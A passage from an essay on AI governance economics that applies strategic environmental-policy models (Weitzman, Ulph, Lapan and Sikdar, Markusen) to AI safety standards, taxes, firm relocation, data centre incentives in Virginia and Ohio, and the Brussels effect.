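This works only if the members' markets are too big for companies to give up. Countries outside the club may retaliate, and their companies can still sell untested models to each other, so members remain exposed to harm that crosses borders. Negotiating everything at once would also be slow. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas to find where international rules would help most. Its criteria are whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can exploit different rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together. Rules for compute providers, the companies that supply chips and data centres, are one area where it finds strong benefits.

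### One tax rate or many standards

Taxes on AI have the same problem as standards. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes may weaken national competitiveness and lead companies to move the activities they can elsewhere. Governments could respond by agreeing on a minimum tax, which might be easier to negotiate than a minimum standard because it is only one number.

Late in his career, Weitzman argued that countries should negotiate a single carbon price rather than separate limits on emissions, with each country keeping the money it collects. When countries negotiate separate limits, each has a reason to ask for a generous limit for itself and strict ones for everybody else. Under a single price, a country that argues for a lower price saves itself some costs, but all the others also cut their emissions less.

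In the ten-jurisdiction version of the opening example, no government required testing that cost 6, because the testing spared its own residents only 2 in harm. If the governments voted on a single rule for all ten, each would compare the cost of 6 with a benefit of 20 and vote in favour.

A common standard would have the same effect here, since the benefit comes from binding everyone to the same thing, and the voters could agree that every developer must test for a month. A price has an advantage when countries' costs differ, because each can respond in its own way. It also has an advantage when negotiators would otherwise have to settle a long list of tests, thresholds and auditing rules one by one. But Weitzman's proposal also relied on a tonne of carbon dioxide being the same everywhere, and AI risk has no such unit. Countries could agree on a minimum tax on compute or profits, but those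 taxes don't reward a developer for making a given model safer.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies. If a country taxes a company at only 5 per cent, other countries can collect the remaining 10, so the low-tax country gains much less by undercutting them. The closest equivalent for an AI safety standard is probably a rule that keeps untested models out of the markets of countries that adopt the standard.

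The rules and official commentary for the single minimum tax rate run to hundreds of pages, because governments had to define profit and decide which tax credits count. The rules also exempt an amount of profit equal to a percentage of the value of a company's buildings and equipment, which would help an AI company with many data centres. If the exemption is 5 per cent, a company with buildings and equipment worth 1,000 and a profit of 100 owes the 15 per cent minimum tax on only 50, so its lowest possible tax bill is 7.5 instead of 15.

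The global minimum tax agreement also lost much of its force in the United States, the country that matters most for AI. In January 2025 the US government declared that the deal had no effect there, and in June the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions. Although over 130 countries had agreed on a rate, a large country could still withdraw its companies when its government changed.

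A minimum tax could even weaken safety standards. When *t* was 5, the laxer testing rule with 50 of extra output looked worth 60 to the government. If a minimum tax raised *t* to 8 and the rule still attracted two units of capital, it would look worth 66, and the government would accept up to 66 of harm to its own residents. Countries that can no longer compete on tax rates gain more from each company they attract, and they can still loosen safety rules to attract companies.

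## Whether the choice of instrument changes the race

The arguments about competition so far depend little on whether governments weaken a tax or a limit. In strategic environmental policy, a branch of environmental economics, the choice matters a good deal, because two governments that compete by cutting pollution taxes can end up with more pollution than if they competed by loosening pollution limits.

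In some models, governments compete to win export sales for their own firms rather than to attract firms. Two countries each have one large firm, and both firms sell to customers in a third country. Barrett (1994), in *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*, showed that this competition can lead governments to set weak standards, meaning that the marginal cost of cutting pollution is lower than the marginal damage from it. Like the tax models, these models apply to AI only by analogy.

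### How a looser rule wins sales

A government that loosens its pollution rule makes it cheaper for its firm to produce one more unit. The firm produces more, the price falls, and the foreign firm cuts back because the market has become less profitable. This cutback keeps the price from falling as far as it otherwise would, so the home firm earns more on everything it sells, at the foreign firm's expense.

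*Environmental Policy and International Trade when Governments and Producers Act Strategically* (Ulph 1996) has a version simple enough to solve by hand. The home firm sells *x* units and the foreign firm sells *y*, at a price of *A* − *x* − *y*. Each unit costs 1 to make and creates one unit of pollution. A firm can clean up *a* units of pollution at a cost of *a*²/2, so the home firm emits *e* = *x* − *a*. Emissions do *e*²/2 of damage, all in the firm's own country. The marginal abatement cost is therefore *a*, and the marginal damage is *e*.

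Nobody in either country buys the product, so each government cares about its firm's profit, any tax revenue and the damage. The tax cancels out because the government collects what the firm pays. If *A* − 1 = 100, the home country's welfare is

(100 − *x* − *y*)*x* − *a*²/2 − *e*²/2.

The figures below are a new calculation from Ulph's formulas, and he doesn't give them himself.

If both governments ignore the effect of their rules on the foreign firm, they set marginal abatement cost equal to marginal damage. Each firm then sells 28.6 units, cleans up half of its pollution and emits 14.3. Each country's welfare is 1,020.

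Either government can do better by moving away from this point on its own. Suppose both use limits and the foreign government keeps its limit at 14.3. The home government does best by raising its own limit to 16.5, which brings it 1,024 and leaves the foreign country with 996. If both use taxes and the foreign government keeps its tax at 14.3, the home government does best by cutting its own tax to 12.0, which brings it 1,031 and leaves the foreign country with 978. The gain from moving alone is nearly three times as large with taxes as with limits.

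### Why a limit weakens the temptation

The difference comes from how a firm reacts when its rival sells more. A firm that pays a tax of *t* on each unit of emissions can always produce another unit at a cost of 1 + *t*. It does best by selling

*x* = (100 − *t* − *y*)/2,

so it cuts its own sales by half a unit for each extra unit that its rival sells.

A firm under a limit has to clean up all the pollution from any extra output, and each further unit costs more to clean up. It does best by selling

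*x* = (100 + *e* − *y*)/3,

so it cuts its sales by only a third of a unit. When it starts to cut back, it saves its most expensive cleaning up first, and the remaining output becomes cheaper to make. It therefore holds on to more of its market.

A government that loosens its rule wants the foreign firm to sell less in response, and it gains less when that firm barely cuts its sales. Solving the two firms' equations together gives the size of the cut. When both firms are under limits and the home government allows one more unit of emissions, the home firm sells 3/8 of a unit more and the foreign firm sells 1/8 less. Under taxes, cutting the home tax by 1 raises home emissions by 5/3 and reduces foreign sales by 1/3, or 1/5 for each additional unit of emissions.

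Each unit that the rival firm cuts from its output raises the price of all *x* units that the home firm sells. So each government loosens its policy until marginal damage exceeds marginal abatement cost by *x*/8 if both use limits, or by *x*/5 if both use taxes.

| | Both ignore the foreign firm | Both use limits | Both use taxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales per firm | 28.6 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
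| Emissions per firm | 14.3 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Marginal abatement cost | 14.3 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Marginal damage | 14.3 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Welfare per country | 1,020 | 1,002 | 986 |

Competition raises emissions by about 15 per cent under limits and 24 per cent under taxes. Each country loses nearly twice as much welfare under taxes as under limits, though still only about 3 per cent.

The two governments could do even better by agreeing on how strict to be. Their best joint limit is 10.3, which would give each 1,034. Part of that gain comes from acting as a cartel, since stricter rules also keep the price up for foreign customers.

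### Choosing the instrument first

So far both governments have used the same instrument. Here, each government first commits to a limit or a tax, then decides how strict it will be. The table shows the home country's welfare.

| | Foreign government uses a limit | Foreign government uses a tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home government uses a limit | 1,001.7 | 1,001.5 |
| Home government uses a tax | 986.2 | 986.2 |

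Each country does better with a limit than with a tax, whatever the other government does, so both governments choose limits. Each government's choice of a limit also benefits the other country, so the choice of instrument isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Deciding how strict to make the limits is a prisoner's dilemma, so the governments would need a treaty only to make them stricter.

If the home government uses a limit and the foreign government uses a tax, the home firm emits 17.8 and the foreign firm emits 16.2. The home government is laxer because the taxed foreign firm readily cuts back when the home firm expands. The home firm, under a limit, cuts back less when the foreign firm expands, so the foreign government gains less from loosening and keeps its tax higher. The advantage of adopting a limit therefore comes mainly from restraining the other government.

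Ulph (1992) reached a similar conclusion earlier in *The Choice of Environmental Policy Instruments and Strategic International Trade*. The paper gives each country a fixed emissions target, so neither can gain by loosening it. The countries do equally well with either instrument if firms choose only how much to sell, but both do better with standards if firms choose capacity before output. Ulph attributes this to the "superior commitment properties" of standards. The instrument therefore matters only when a government or firm can gain an advantage over a rival by moving early.

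Limits have a drawback for a country that wants to lead by example. When one country tightens its limit, its firm sells less and the other country's firm wants to sell more. The second firm would have to clean up all the extra pollution at rising cost, so its government loosens the limit a little. With taxes, the second firm's extra sales add to emissions and damage, so its government raises the tax. In the example, tightening one country's limit by 10 leads the other to loosen its limit by 0.9, while raising one country's tax by 10 leads the other to raise its tax by 1.1.

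These reactions are small, but they work against the common minimum standard that people who fear a race usually want. Sturm and Ulph (2002), in *Environment and trade*, warn that when a minimum forces some countries to tighten their limits, others may relax theirs, and some countries may end up worse off than they would be without an agreement. A minimum tax doesn't have this problem.

### When demand or costs are uncertain

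In Ulph's example, the governments know as much as the firms do. *Second Best Environmental Policies under Uncertainty* (Antoniou, Hatzipanayotou and Koundouri, 2009) assumes that the firms know more. Each government chooses an instrument and then its level before the firms learn how strong demand is and what cleaning up will cost. The firms then compete.

Uncertainty can favor taxes because a taxed firm is more flexible. It can sell more when demand is unexpectedly strong and clean up more when doing so is unexpectedly cheap. As in Weitzman's model, however, emissions then vary too, which is harmful when damage rises steeply. Let *g* be the slope of marginal abatement cost and *k* the slope of marginal damage, both 1 in Ulph's example. Antoniou and colleagues find that a limit is always better when there is little or no uncertainty.

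When uncertainty is large, whether both governments choose taxes depends on *k*. If *g* is 1, both choose taxes when *k* is between 0.2 and 0.83 if demand is uncertain, but only between 0.2 and 0.52 if costs are uncertain. Below 0.2, competing governments wouldn't tax pollution at all. In the original example *k* is 1, so no amount of uncertainty would make both governments prefer taxes.

By Weitzman's rule, a single government with uncertain costs should prefer a tax whenever *k* is less than *g*, however small the uncertainty. When governments compete, limits remain an equilibrium choice for any value of *g* if *k* is 2 or more. Competition therefore strengthens the case for limits.

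The uncertainty also has to be very large. With *g* at 1 and *k* at 0.4, the formulas give each country 1,026 under limits and 998 under taxes without uncertainty. For taxes to be better whatever the other government does, the standard deviation of demand would have to be about 32, when demand is expected to exceed cost by 100. This figure is rough because, with that much uncertainty, the limit may stop binding in a bad year. Demand for a new technology might be that hard to predict over several years.

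The equivalent figure for costs is 22, while the tax would be only about 4.5. A firm whose marginal costs came out 22 higher than expected would stop cleaning up altogether, but the formulas give a negative amount of cleanup. Cost shocks small enough to avoid this are too small to make taxes better in this example. Antoniou and colleagues are right that enough uncertainty can reverse the result, but at these slopes only uncertainty about demand could plausibly do so.

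Uncertainty about the damage makes no difference to the ranking, as in Weitzman's model, provided it is unrelated to the other kinds.

### Research spending and customers at home

Firms can also act strategically by spending money before they compete. In Ulph's full model, a firm that spends *R* on research can then make *x* units for *x*²/(4*R*). Its total cost is lowest when it spends *x*/2 on research. That total is *x*, which gives the unit cost of 1 used earlier. But a firm may spend more than *x*/2, because lower production costs let it sell more and lead its rival to sell less.

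This doesn't reverse Ulph's result. Firms that overspend on research reduce their governments' incentive to loosen the rules but don't eliminate it. When governments and firms both act strategically, the distortions to pollution rules and to research spending are larger under taxes than under standards. Welfare is also lower than when only one side acts strategically. The larger distortions under taxes would be a further reason to prefer standards for an industry that spends as heavily on research as AI does.

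Domestic consumers are a bigger problem for the result. Antoniou and colleagues describe another article by Ulph, from 1996, which assumes that governments follow international agreements and don't set their policies strategically. In that article, a standard gives higher welfare to a country that mainly produces the polluting good, but a tax gives higher welfare to one that consumes a significant amount of it.

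The original example gives a rough idea of why. If both governments switch from limits to taxes, the two exporting countries together lose 31. The price also falls, and customers gain 38. Ulph's example ignores that gain because all the customers live elsewhere. If half of them lived in each exporting country, and the levels of policy didn't change, taxes would be better for everyone together. (In practice the levels would change, because governments would start to consider their own customers.)

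The race also looks better when customers are counted. When governments compete through limits, the exporters lose 38 and customers gain 60, compared with both governments ignoring the foreign firm. Two large firms sell too little when left alone, and looser rules happen to correct that. For AI, then, how bad the race looks depends partly on whether one thinks people have too little or too much access to the most capable models.

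### Competition over prices and tradable limits

Ulph's firms choose how much to sell. If they choose prices instead, governments tend to set stricter rules than the damage to their own countries justifies. This is because a stricter rule raises the home firm's costs, so it charges more. The foreign firm, which sells a similar but not identical product, can then charge more too, and this brings some customers back to the home firm.

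In another paper, also called *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, Ulph finds that this distortion is larger under standards than under taxes when only governments act strategically. Both results are the opposite of what happens when firms choose quantities. If firms also act strategically, governments that use taxes set them too low, so the direction of the error depends on whether firms act strategically.

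In *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Market Share Rivalry under Differentiated Bertrand Oligopoly*, Lapan and Sikdar combine price competition with pollution that harms both countries equally. They also add tradable limits, with each government issuing permits that firms in either country can buy.

In an invented example based on their formulas, each country has one firm. A firm's sales fall by one unit when it raises its price by 1, and rise by half a unit when its rival does the same. Each firm would sell 100 units if both priced at production cost. Each unit creates one unit of pollution, which the firm can clean up at the same cost as before, and each country suffers damage equal to a quarter of the square of total emissions.

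| | Taxes | Separate limits | Tradable limits | Joint policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to a firm of one more unit of emissions | 28.6 | 30.1 | 31.6 | 40.0 |
| Emissions per country | 28.6 | 26.5 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Welfare per country | 3,673 | 3,754 | 3,823 | 4,000 |

The order of the columns holds generally in Lapan and Sikdar's symmetric model. Taxes do worst partly because of leakage. When the home government raises its tax, the foreign firm gains customers and emits more, so the home country gets back some of the pollution it prevented. Under a fixed limit, the foreign firm has to clean up any extra pollution from serving those customers.

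Tradable limits do best because an extra permit also helps the foreign firm. Both firms pay the same price for permits, and if the countries are identical, each firm uses half of any extra permits. The foreign firm's costs fall and it lowers its price, so the home firm loses part of what its government was trying to gain.

The same mechanism works when firms choose quantities. *Tradable permits vs ecological dumping when governments act non-cooperatively* (Antoniou, Hatzipanayotou and Koundouri, 2014) finds that each government does better if it allows permits to be traded, whatever the other government does. With an efficient permit market, governments even have an incentive to tighten their rules. The incentive to relax them may return, more weakly, if some firms are large enough to influence the permit price, as some probably would be in a market for a handful of frontier developers.

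Tradable limits can also shift competition to another problem. *On The Strategic Effect of International Permits Trading on Local Pollution* (Antoniou and Kyriakopoulou, 2015) models a cross-border pollutant alongside a local one that each government still controls. In the model, making permits for the cross-border pollutant tradable increases local pollution and lowers welfare. Revesz similarly warned that a federal rule on one problem would move competition to another.

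Limits have an advantage even if neither firm has market power. Lapan and Sikdar's earlier paper, *Strategic Environmental Policy under Free Trade with Transboundary Pollution* (2007), finds that free trade can cause a race to the bottom when pollution crosses borders, but not if governments use fixed quotas. In their model, governments relax their rules only because of leakage, which occurs when stricter rules at home increase pollution abroad. Tradable permits don't prevent the race unless the pollution harms everyone equally wherever it occurs.

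Limits therefore do better more often than taxes in these models, but the exceptions arise under ordinary conditions, such as when firms have customers at home or compete on price. Sturm and Ulph reviewed the wider literature and found no robust conclusion that competition between countries leads to a race to the bottom. They also found little evidence that countries weaken environmental rules to help their exporters.

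### How far AI risk resembles pollution

To apply these models to AI, one could treat the AI services a developer sells as output, its safety work as cleanup, and the risk that remains as emissions. The models fit well in some respects, since a few large developers compete for customers around the world and their governments want them to win.

Whether a standard restrains the other government depends on the type of standard. In Ulph's model, a limit on pollution makes a firm less willing to change its output, because each extra sale requires more cleaning up. A cap on the total harm from misuse of a model might work the same way if a regulator could measure that harm, since a developer with more users would have to monitor them more carefully to stay under the cap.

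A month of testing before release, by contrast, costs the developer $10 million whether the model attracts a thousand users or a hundred million. Dropping the requirement would save the developer that money but would not change the cost of serving one more user. In Ulph's model, the developer would then sell no more than before, the foreign developer would sell no less, and the government would gain only the saving. So the conduct standards that regulators can most easily enforce are ones that governments have no reason to weaken in order to take sales from foreign developers.

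They do give a government another reason to loosen its rules, because a month of testing delays the release and a foreign developer may win customers in that time. Ulph's model leaves out this delay because both firms sell at the same moment. It also assumes that a firm sells less when its rival expands, whereas a developer that falls behind may cut corners on safety instead, as participants tended to do in the AI race experiment described at the start. If real developers behave like that, a government that loosens its rules will win its own developer fewer sales than it expects and make the foreign competitor more reckless.

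A cap on compute is most like the limit in Ulph's model, and might work even better. Suppose a developer needs a fixed amount of compute for each unit of service and has already reached its cap. If a foreign rival expands a little, the developer will still sell the same amount, so the foreign government can't win customers from it by loosening its own rules. But this only lasts until the developer finds a way to provide the same service with less compute, which AI companies work hard to do.

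Ulph's tax on emissions also has no close equivalent in AI policy yet. A government that cut a tax on AI tokens would help its developer sell more, which could still start a race to lower tax rates. But the models of pollution taxes don't show how that would affect safety.

AI risk also doesn't rise with sales as steadily as pollution rises with production. The comparison with pollution suits fraud better than a stolen model or an accident during training, as does Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption that harm grows with the number of users. The comparison fits a catastrophe especially badly if most of the victims live elsewhere, because all the damage in Ulph's example falls at home.

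Governments also have other ways to help their developers. Barrett found that weak standards improve competitiveness less efficiently than an export subsidy or a research subsidy. According to Sturm and Ulph, competitiveness gives governments a reason to distort environmental policy only if something restricts their trade policy, as trade agreements often do in manufacturing. But a government that wants its AI developers to win foreign customers can pay for research, build power stations for them or buy their products. It might still prefer to weaken a safety rule because that doesn't appear in the budget, although this could leave its residents worse off than a subsidy would.

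Even where the analogy holds, the choice between a limit and a tax changed each country's welfare by less than 2 per cent in Ulph's example. A government could easily lose more than that by choosing an instrument whose target it can't measure. Both firms in the example also stay in their own countries however strict the rules become, so neither government risks losing its firm altogether.

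## How easily AI firms can move

A government that fears losing its AI industry needs to know which part would leave. An AI company has a legal seat, staff, training runs, data centres and users, and these are often in different places. A rule may drive out one of these without moving the others.

### What can leave, and how quickly

The legal seat is the easiest part of a company to move. In January 2024 a Delaware court cancelled Elon Musk's pay deal at Tesla, and by mid-June the shareholders had voted to make Tesla a Texas company, which did not require moving any factories. Similarly, in 2018, shortly before the EU's data protection law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, so that the law would not cover them. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies also transfer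 intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, and a trained model is an intangible asset.

Staff are harder to move. When Musk announced in July 2024 that the social media company X would move its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas, the company sent its San Francisco employees to offices in San Jose and Palo Alto, both in California.

A developer can start its next training run wherever it can use a data centre with enough chips. Access to chips is the constraint, because the model itself is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in under half an hour.

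Data centres cost far more to move. Operators reported investing $48.6 billion in Virginia in the 2025 financial year, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. Contracts also tie some data centres to their sites. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule under which large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

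But much of the money goes on equipment that doesn't last. Operators might buy new server racks every couple of years, according to CBS News' *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure*, and could put them in another state. They can also cancel buildings they haven't started. Virginia had 6,426 megawatts of capacity operating in mid-2025 and more than 24,000 planned, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Deadlocked on Data Center Tax Incentive* (2026). A state that becomes too expensive will probably lose some of its planned data centres long before it loses existing ones.

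AI firms can move the computers that serve their users, though the users hardly move. A signal can cross the Atlantic and return in under a tenth of a second, a delay few people would notice while waiting for a chatbot to answer.

### Where the rule applies

If a rule or tax applies where a company develops its models, the company can escape it by developing them elsewhere. If it applies where people use the models, the company can escape it only by giving up its customers there.

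Suppose a developer earns 20 a year from customers in one jurisdiction and also develops its models there. If a rule covers every model that people use in the jurisdiction and costs 5 to follow, the developer complies and keeps 15. If the rule costs 25, the developer would lose 5 by complying, so it leaves the market. Now suppose it could develop its models abroad for an extra 3 a year.

| | Compliance costs 5 | Compliance costs 25 |
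| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule applies where people use the model | Complies and keeps 15 | Leaves the market and keeps 0 |
| Rule applies where the company develops it, with no other site | Complies and keeps 15 | Closes and keeps 0 |
| Rule applies where the company develops it, with a site abroad for 3 | Moves development and keeps 17 | Moves development and keeps 17 |

The foreign site makes no difference under the first rule. Under the second, it lowers the maximum the government can make the developer spend from 20 to 3. If the developer moves, the jurisdiction loses the industry and its residents keep using a model that nobody had to test.

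The test's cost of 25 also matters less if several markets require the same test. If two markets each bring in 20 and accept the same test results, the developer earns 40, pays 25 for the test and keeps 15. A small jurisdiction can therefore require an expensive test if larger ones require it too.

As with standards, how easily a firm can avoid a tax by moving depends on where the tax applies. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose applies where people use the AI, regardless of where the company hosts the model. A tax on a data centre's electricity or water applies where the computing happens, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies may respond by looking for the jurisdiction with the lowest taxes or moving computation abroad. For a government worried about losing firms, where a measure applies probably matters more than whether it is a tax or a standard.

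Rules on use, like a limit on the number of users, do little about theft before release or about a dangerous model that a company only uses internally. A government can try to cover these risks by making market access depend on how the developer trained and guarded the model, but its inspectors then need access to sites in other countries. It is also hard to keep people from downloading a model whose weights are public.

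Developers can also sell in laxer markets what they can't sell in strict ones. McAusland (2003) explains in *Harmonizing Emissions Policy in Symmetric Countries* that, in ordinary trade, World Trade Organization rules let a government apply the same product standard to everything sold within its borders, wherever it was made, if the standard has a scientific basis. But between 1997 and 2000, American companies legally exported about 65 million pounds of pesticides that the United States had banned, severely restricted or never registered for use at home.

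McAusland models two identical countries. When each sets its own rule, local consumers can't avoid it, but producers have an outlet in exports. A common standard closes that outlet, so producers bear more of the cost. A government that mostly serves its producers may then want a weaker rule than it would have chosen alone. If enough of the harm also stays local, the common standard leaves both the environment and overall welfare worse off. By analogy, a country with powerful AI companies might accept strict rules at home but resist them in a treaty that covered its export markets.

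### When a plant can move

Some economic models, unlike the export models in the previous section, let firms choose where to build. These models are about factories and local pollution, and apply to AI only by analogy.

*Environmental Policy When Market Structure and Plant Locations Are Endogenous* (Markusen, Morey and Olewiler, 1990 working paper, published in 1993) starts with two regions and one firm based in each. A firm pays a fixed cost to exist and another for each plant. It can supply the other region by building a plant there or by shipping goods at a cost. Each unit of output creates one unit of pollution, which harms only the region where it is produced. Region A taxes pollution, but region B does not.

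In their main example, both firms start with plants in both regions and charge a price that works out at 6.4.

| Tax per unit in region A | What the firms do |
| --- | --- |
| 0 or 0.2 | Both keep plants in both regions |
| 0.4 | One firm closes, and the other keeps plants in both regions |
| 0.6 | A's firm keeps both plants, and B's firm closes its plant in A and ships goods there |
| 0.8 | A's firm closes, and B's firm supplies both regions from B |

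A small tax reduces pollution a little, as textbook theory suggests, but a slightly larger one makes a firm close. Closures happen at low tax rates because each firm starts with a profit of only 960 after paying 40,000 in fixed costs. A company with large profits would stay open at much higher rates.

Region A does best with a tax of about 0.425, which is just enough to make B's firm close its plant in A while A's own firm stays. If residents mind pollution 20 per cent more, A does best with a tax of at least 0.79, which drives out all production. A fairly small change in preferences is therefore enough to move the government from wanting to keep a plant to wanting none.

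Another of their examples shows how relaxing rules to help exporters can backfire. Fixed costs differ from those in the previous example, and each firm starts with one plant at home. A government that expected the plants to stay where they are would subsidise pollution by 1.5 a unit to help its firm win foreign sales. But the subsidy also attracts a plant from the foreign firm, and the extra pollution cuts the region's welfare from 58,556 to 33,483. The best policy is a tax of 0.275.

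Only one government acts in that paper. *Noncooperative Equilibria in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations are Endogenous* (1995), the working paper for the two-region model discussed earlier with Revesz, lets both governments set environmental policy. Hoel (1997) does the same for two countries in *Environmental Policy with Endogenous Plant Locations*. In both models, governments can end up too lax or too strict.

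In an invented example, a plant brings its host region 10 in wages and taxes, and its product is worth 5 to the residents of each of two regions, wherever the plant is. If the plant causes 6 in local harm, the host gains 4, and each government will give up as much as 4 in lower taxes or weaker rules to win it. If it causes 14 in local harm, the host loses 4. Each government then wants the plant in the other region and tightens its rules until the plant closes, even though the two regions together would have gained 6 from it.

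An AI developer's office is more like the first plant, because it does little harm locally. A data centre could be like either plant, because its neighbours bear the noise and the strain on the electricity grid.

### What happened with factories

Pollution rules usually apply where a factory operates, so studies of them give some idea of how rules on AI development might affect where companies go. These studies are less useful for understanding rules on AI use.

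The early studies found that environmental rules had very little effect. Oates describes one by Virginia McConnell and Robert Schwab, in which regional differences in these rules had no apparent influence on where car companies put American assembly plants. Another, by James Tobey, found that strict rules had no visible effect on countries' exports.

Later studies with better data found larger effects. In the United States, areas that fail to meet federal air standards have to regulate polluters more tightly than areas that meet them. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson estimated that polluting industries opened new plants at a rate 26 to 45 per cent higher in the areas that met the standards. Other work found that strict rules influenced where foreign multinationals built and slowed job growth in polluting industries. Earlier studies probably found less partly because they mostly compared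 places at a single time, and places with many factories tend to have both strict rules and other attractions for industry.

Those effects can be large for one industry but small for the whole economy. The review that Abiri cites, *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), finds significant short-run effects on where plants locate, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but these effects are small compared with general trends in production.

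AI companies may respond more or less than factories. A factory that moves to the next county keeps its customers and legal system, which a company moving abroad may not. But a developer pays no shipping costs on a model it trains elsewhere. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) predicts that developers might move when safety audits become too burdensome, but names no developer that has done so.

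### American states and data centres

States compete openly for data centres. CBS News reports that 38 states offer them a sales tax break, so a state that drops its own may lose investment.

Virginia has offered a tax break since 2010. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, with 13 per cent of reported global capacity, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. The tax break is one reason for this, and the region's strong fibre network is another. Industry representatives unanimously told the commission that losing the break would hurt the state, but they have an interest in keeping it.

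Louise Lucas, who leads the state Senate, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) that the tax break's annual cost had grown from $1.4 million to about $1.9 billion. Mondaq cites the commission's estimate that the state recovers about 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar it gives up. Some local governments do much better. Data centres provide 40 per cent of Loudoun County's tax revenue, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*, so the county has a strong reason to keep them even if the state loses money on the break.

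After a long dispute over whether to repeal its tax break for data centres, Virginia kept it and added a tax on their electricity. The tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour took effect on 1 July 2026 and expires after two years. According to National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year. That cap is less than a third of what the tax break costs.

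The cap also weakens the tax as a way to slow growth. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the industry reaches the $600 million cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, or roughly 6,200 megawatts running all year. Virginia already had slightly more capacity than that in 2025. Above that level, adding data centres doesn't raise the industry's total tax, although each operator's share still depends on how much electricity it uses. The industry's lobby group said the deal could make Virginia less attractive to investors, but it's too early to tell.

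Ohio went further on incentives. In late 2024 its tax department expected its sales tax break for data centres to cost $136 million in the 2025 financial year. The break cost nearly $1.6 billion in calendar 2025, about 6 per cent of the $27.2 billion that recipients reported investing that year. Governor Mike DeWine vetoed a repeal in the summer of 2025 but paused new applications in May 2026. News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers* says the pause left existing deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in place. Business groups and labour unions warned that investment would go to other states.

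The state legislature then failed to agree on a replacement. *Tax dispute derails Ohio effort to regulate data centers* (Tomich, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagreed over how large the incentives should be, which probably delayed any action until at least the autumn. By August, DeWine was leaving the decision to the next governor (Donaldson, 2026, *DeWine*). Utah has also moved to limit its incentives or attach conditions to them, according to Faivre and Cen.

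Ohio has behaved like both kinds of government in the plant-location models, those that try to attract plants and those that try to keep them out. It spent years paying to attract data centres, and in 2026 some residents began a campaign for a referendum to ban the largest ones. This suggests that competition for a mobile industry can weaken once voters see the burdens it places on them.

These disputes are about local burdens, though, and have little to do with whether AI models are safe. One Ohio utility announced a $27 increase in residential bills for June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. People nearby pay that whether the data centre runs a dangerous model or a harmless one. If the data centre moves away, the burden goes with it, but they still face the risk from the model. The taxes and pauses show that a state will risk losing investment to spare its own residents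 a visible burden, which is weak evidence that it would do so to protect people elsewhere from an uncertain harm.

### Delayed products and threats to leave

Companies facing rules on use have so far mostly delayed products. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the country's privacy regulator acted against it, and restored the service four weeks later with new privacy information and age checks. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023, then added the EU in July. Citing EU competition law, Apple withheld its main AI features from European iPhones until the end of March 2025, five months after American users got them.

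Meta held out for longer. In 2024 it refused to let companies based in the EU license its Llama models that can process images, though it still offered them text-only models. These disputes all concerned privacy or competition rules. They suggest that users in a strict market may wait months for a product, but they don't show how developers would respond to an expensive safety test.

Threats to leave have been less reliable. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, replied that the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based, so moving would not exempt them.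 The governor vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested.

Some companies do carry out their threats. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay news publishers, Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. News was worth much less to Meta than search was to Google. Meta also kept the rest of its Canadian business, so it gave up far less than a company that left the country would.

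A company usually knows its moving costs and has a reason to understate them. Before weakening a rule, a government can at least check whether the rule would still apply to the company after a move, and roughly how much profit the company would lose by leaving the market.

### When one market's rules spread

The "Brussels effect", which the law professor Anu Bradford named in 2012, requires a large market, a capable regulator and a willingness to set strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and selling one version worldwide must be cheaper for the company than making a separate one for Europe.

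AI companies often don't meet the last condition. Suppose following a rule costs a developer 5 in Europe alone and 12 everywhere. The developer will follow it everywhere only if keeping a separate European version costs more than 7. Turning off a chatbot feature for European users costs almost nothing. But if the rule changes how the developer trains the model, a separate version may need another training run, which can cost more than following the rule everywhere.

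Companies responded very differently to the EU's 2018 data protection law. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide, while Facebook moved 1.5 billion users out of its reach. Lancieri and colleagues have doubts about a Brussels effect for AI because of similar behaviour by Meta and Apple.

A safety test required in one jurisdiction may only partly protect people in others. If a developer has to test a model before selling it in Europe, the results will apply to the same model everywhere, and other governments could ask to see them at little extra cost. But if the test reveals a problem, the developer might add a safeguard only for European users.

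## What changes when the harm could be catastrophic and cross borders

How much a government gains from a strict rule depends on where the harm would otherwise fall. Oates divides pollution into three cases on this basis, and AI harms include all three kinds.

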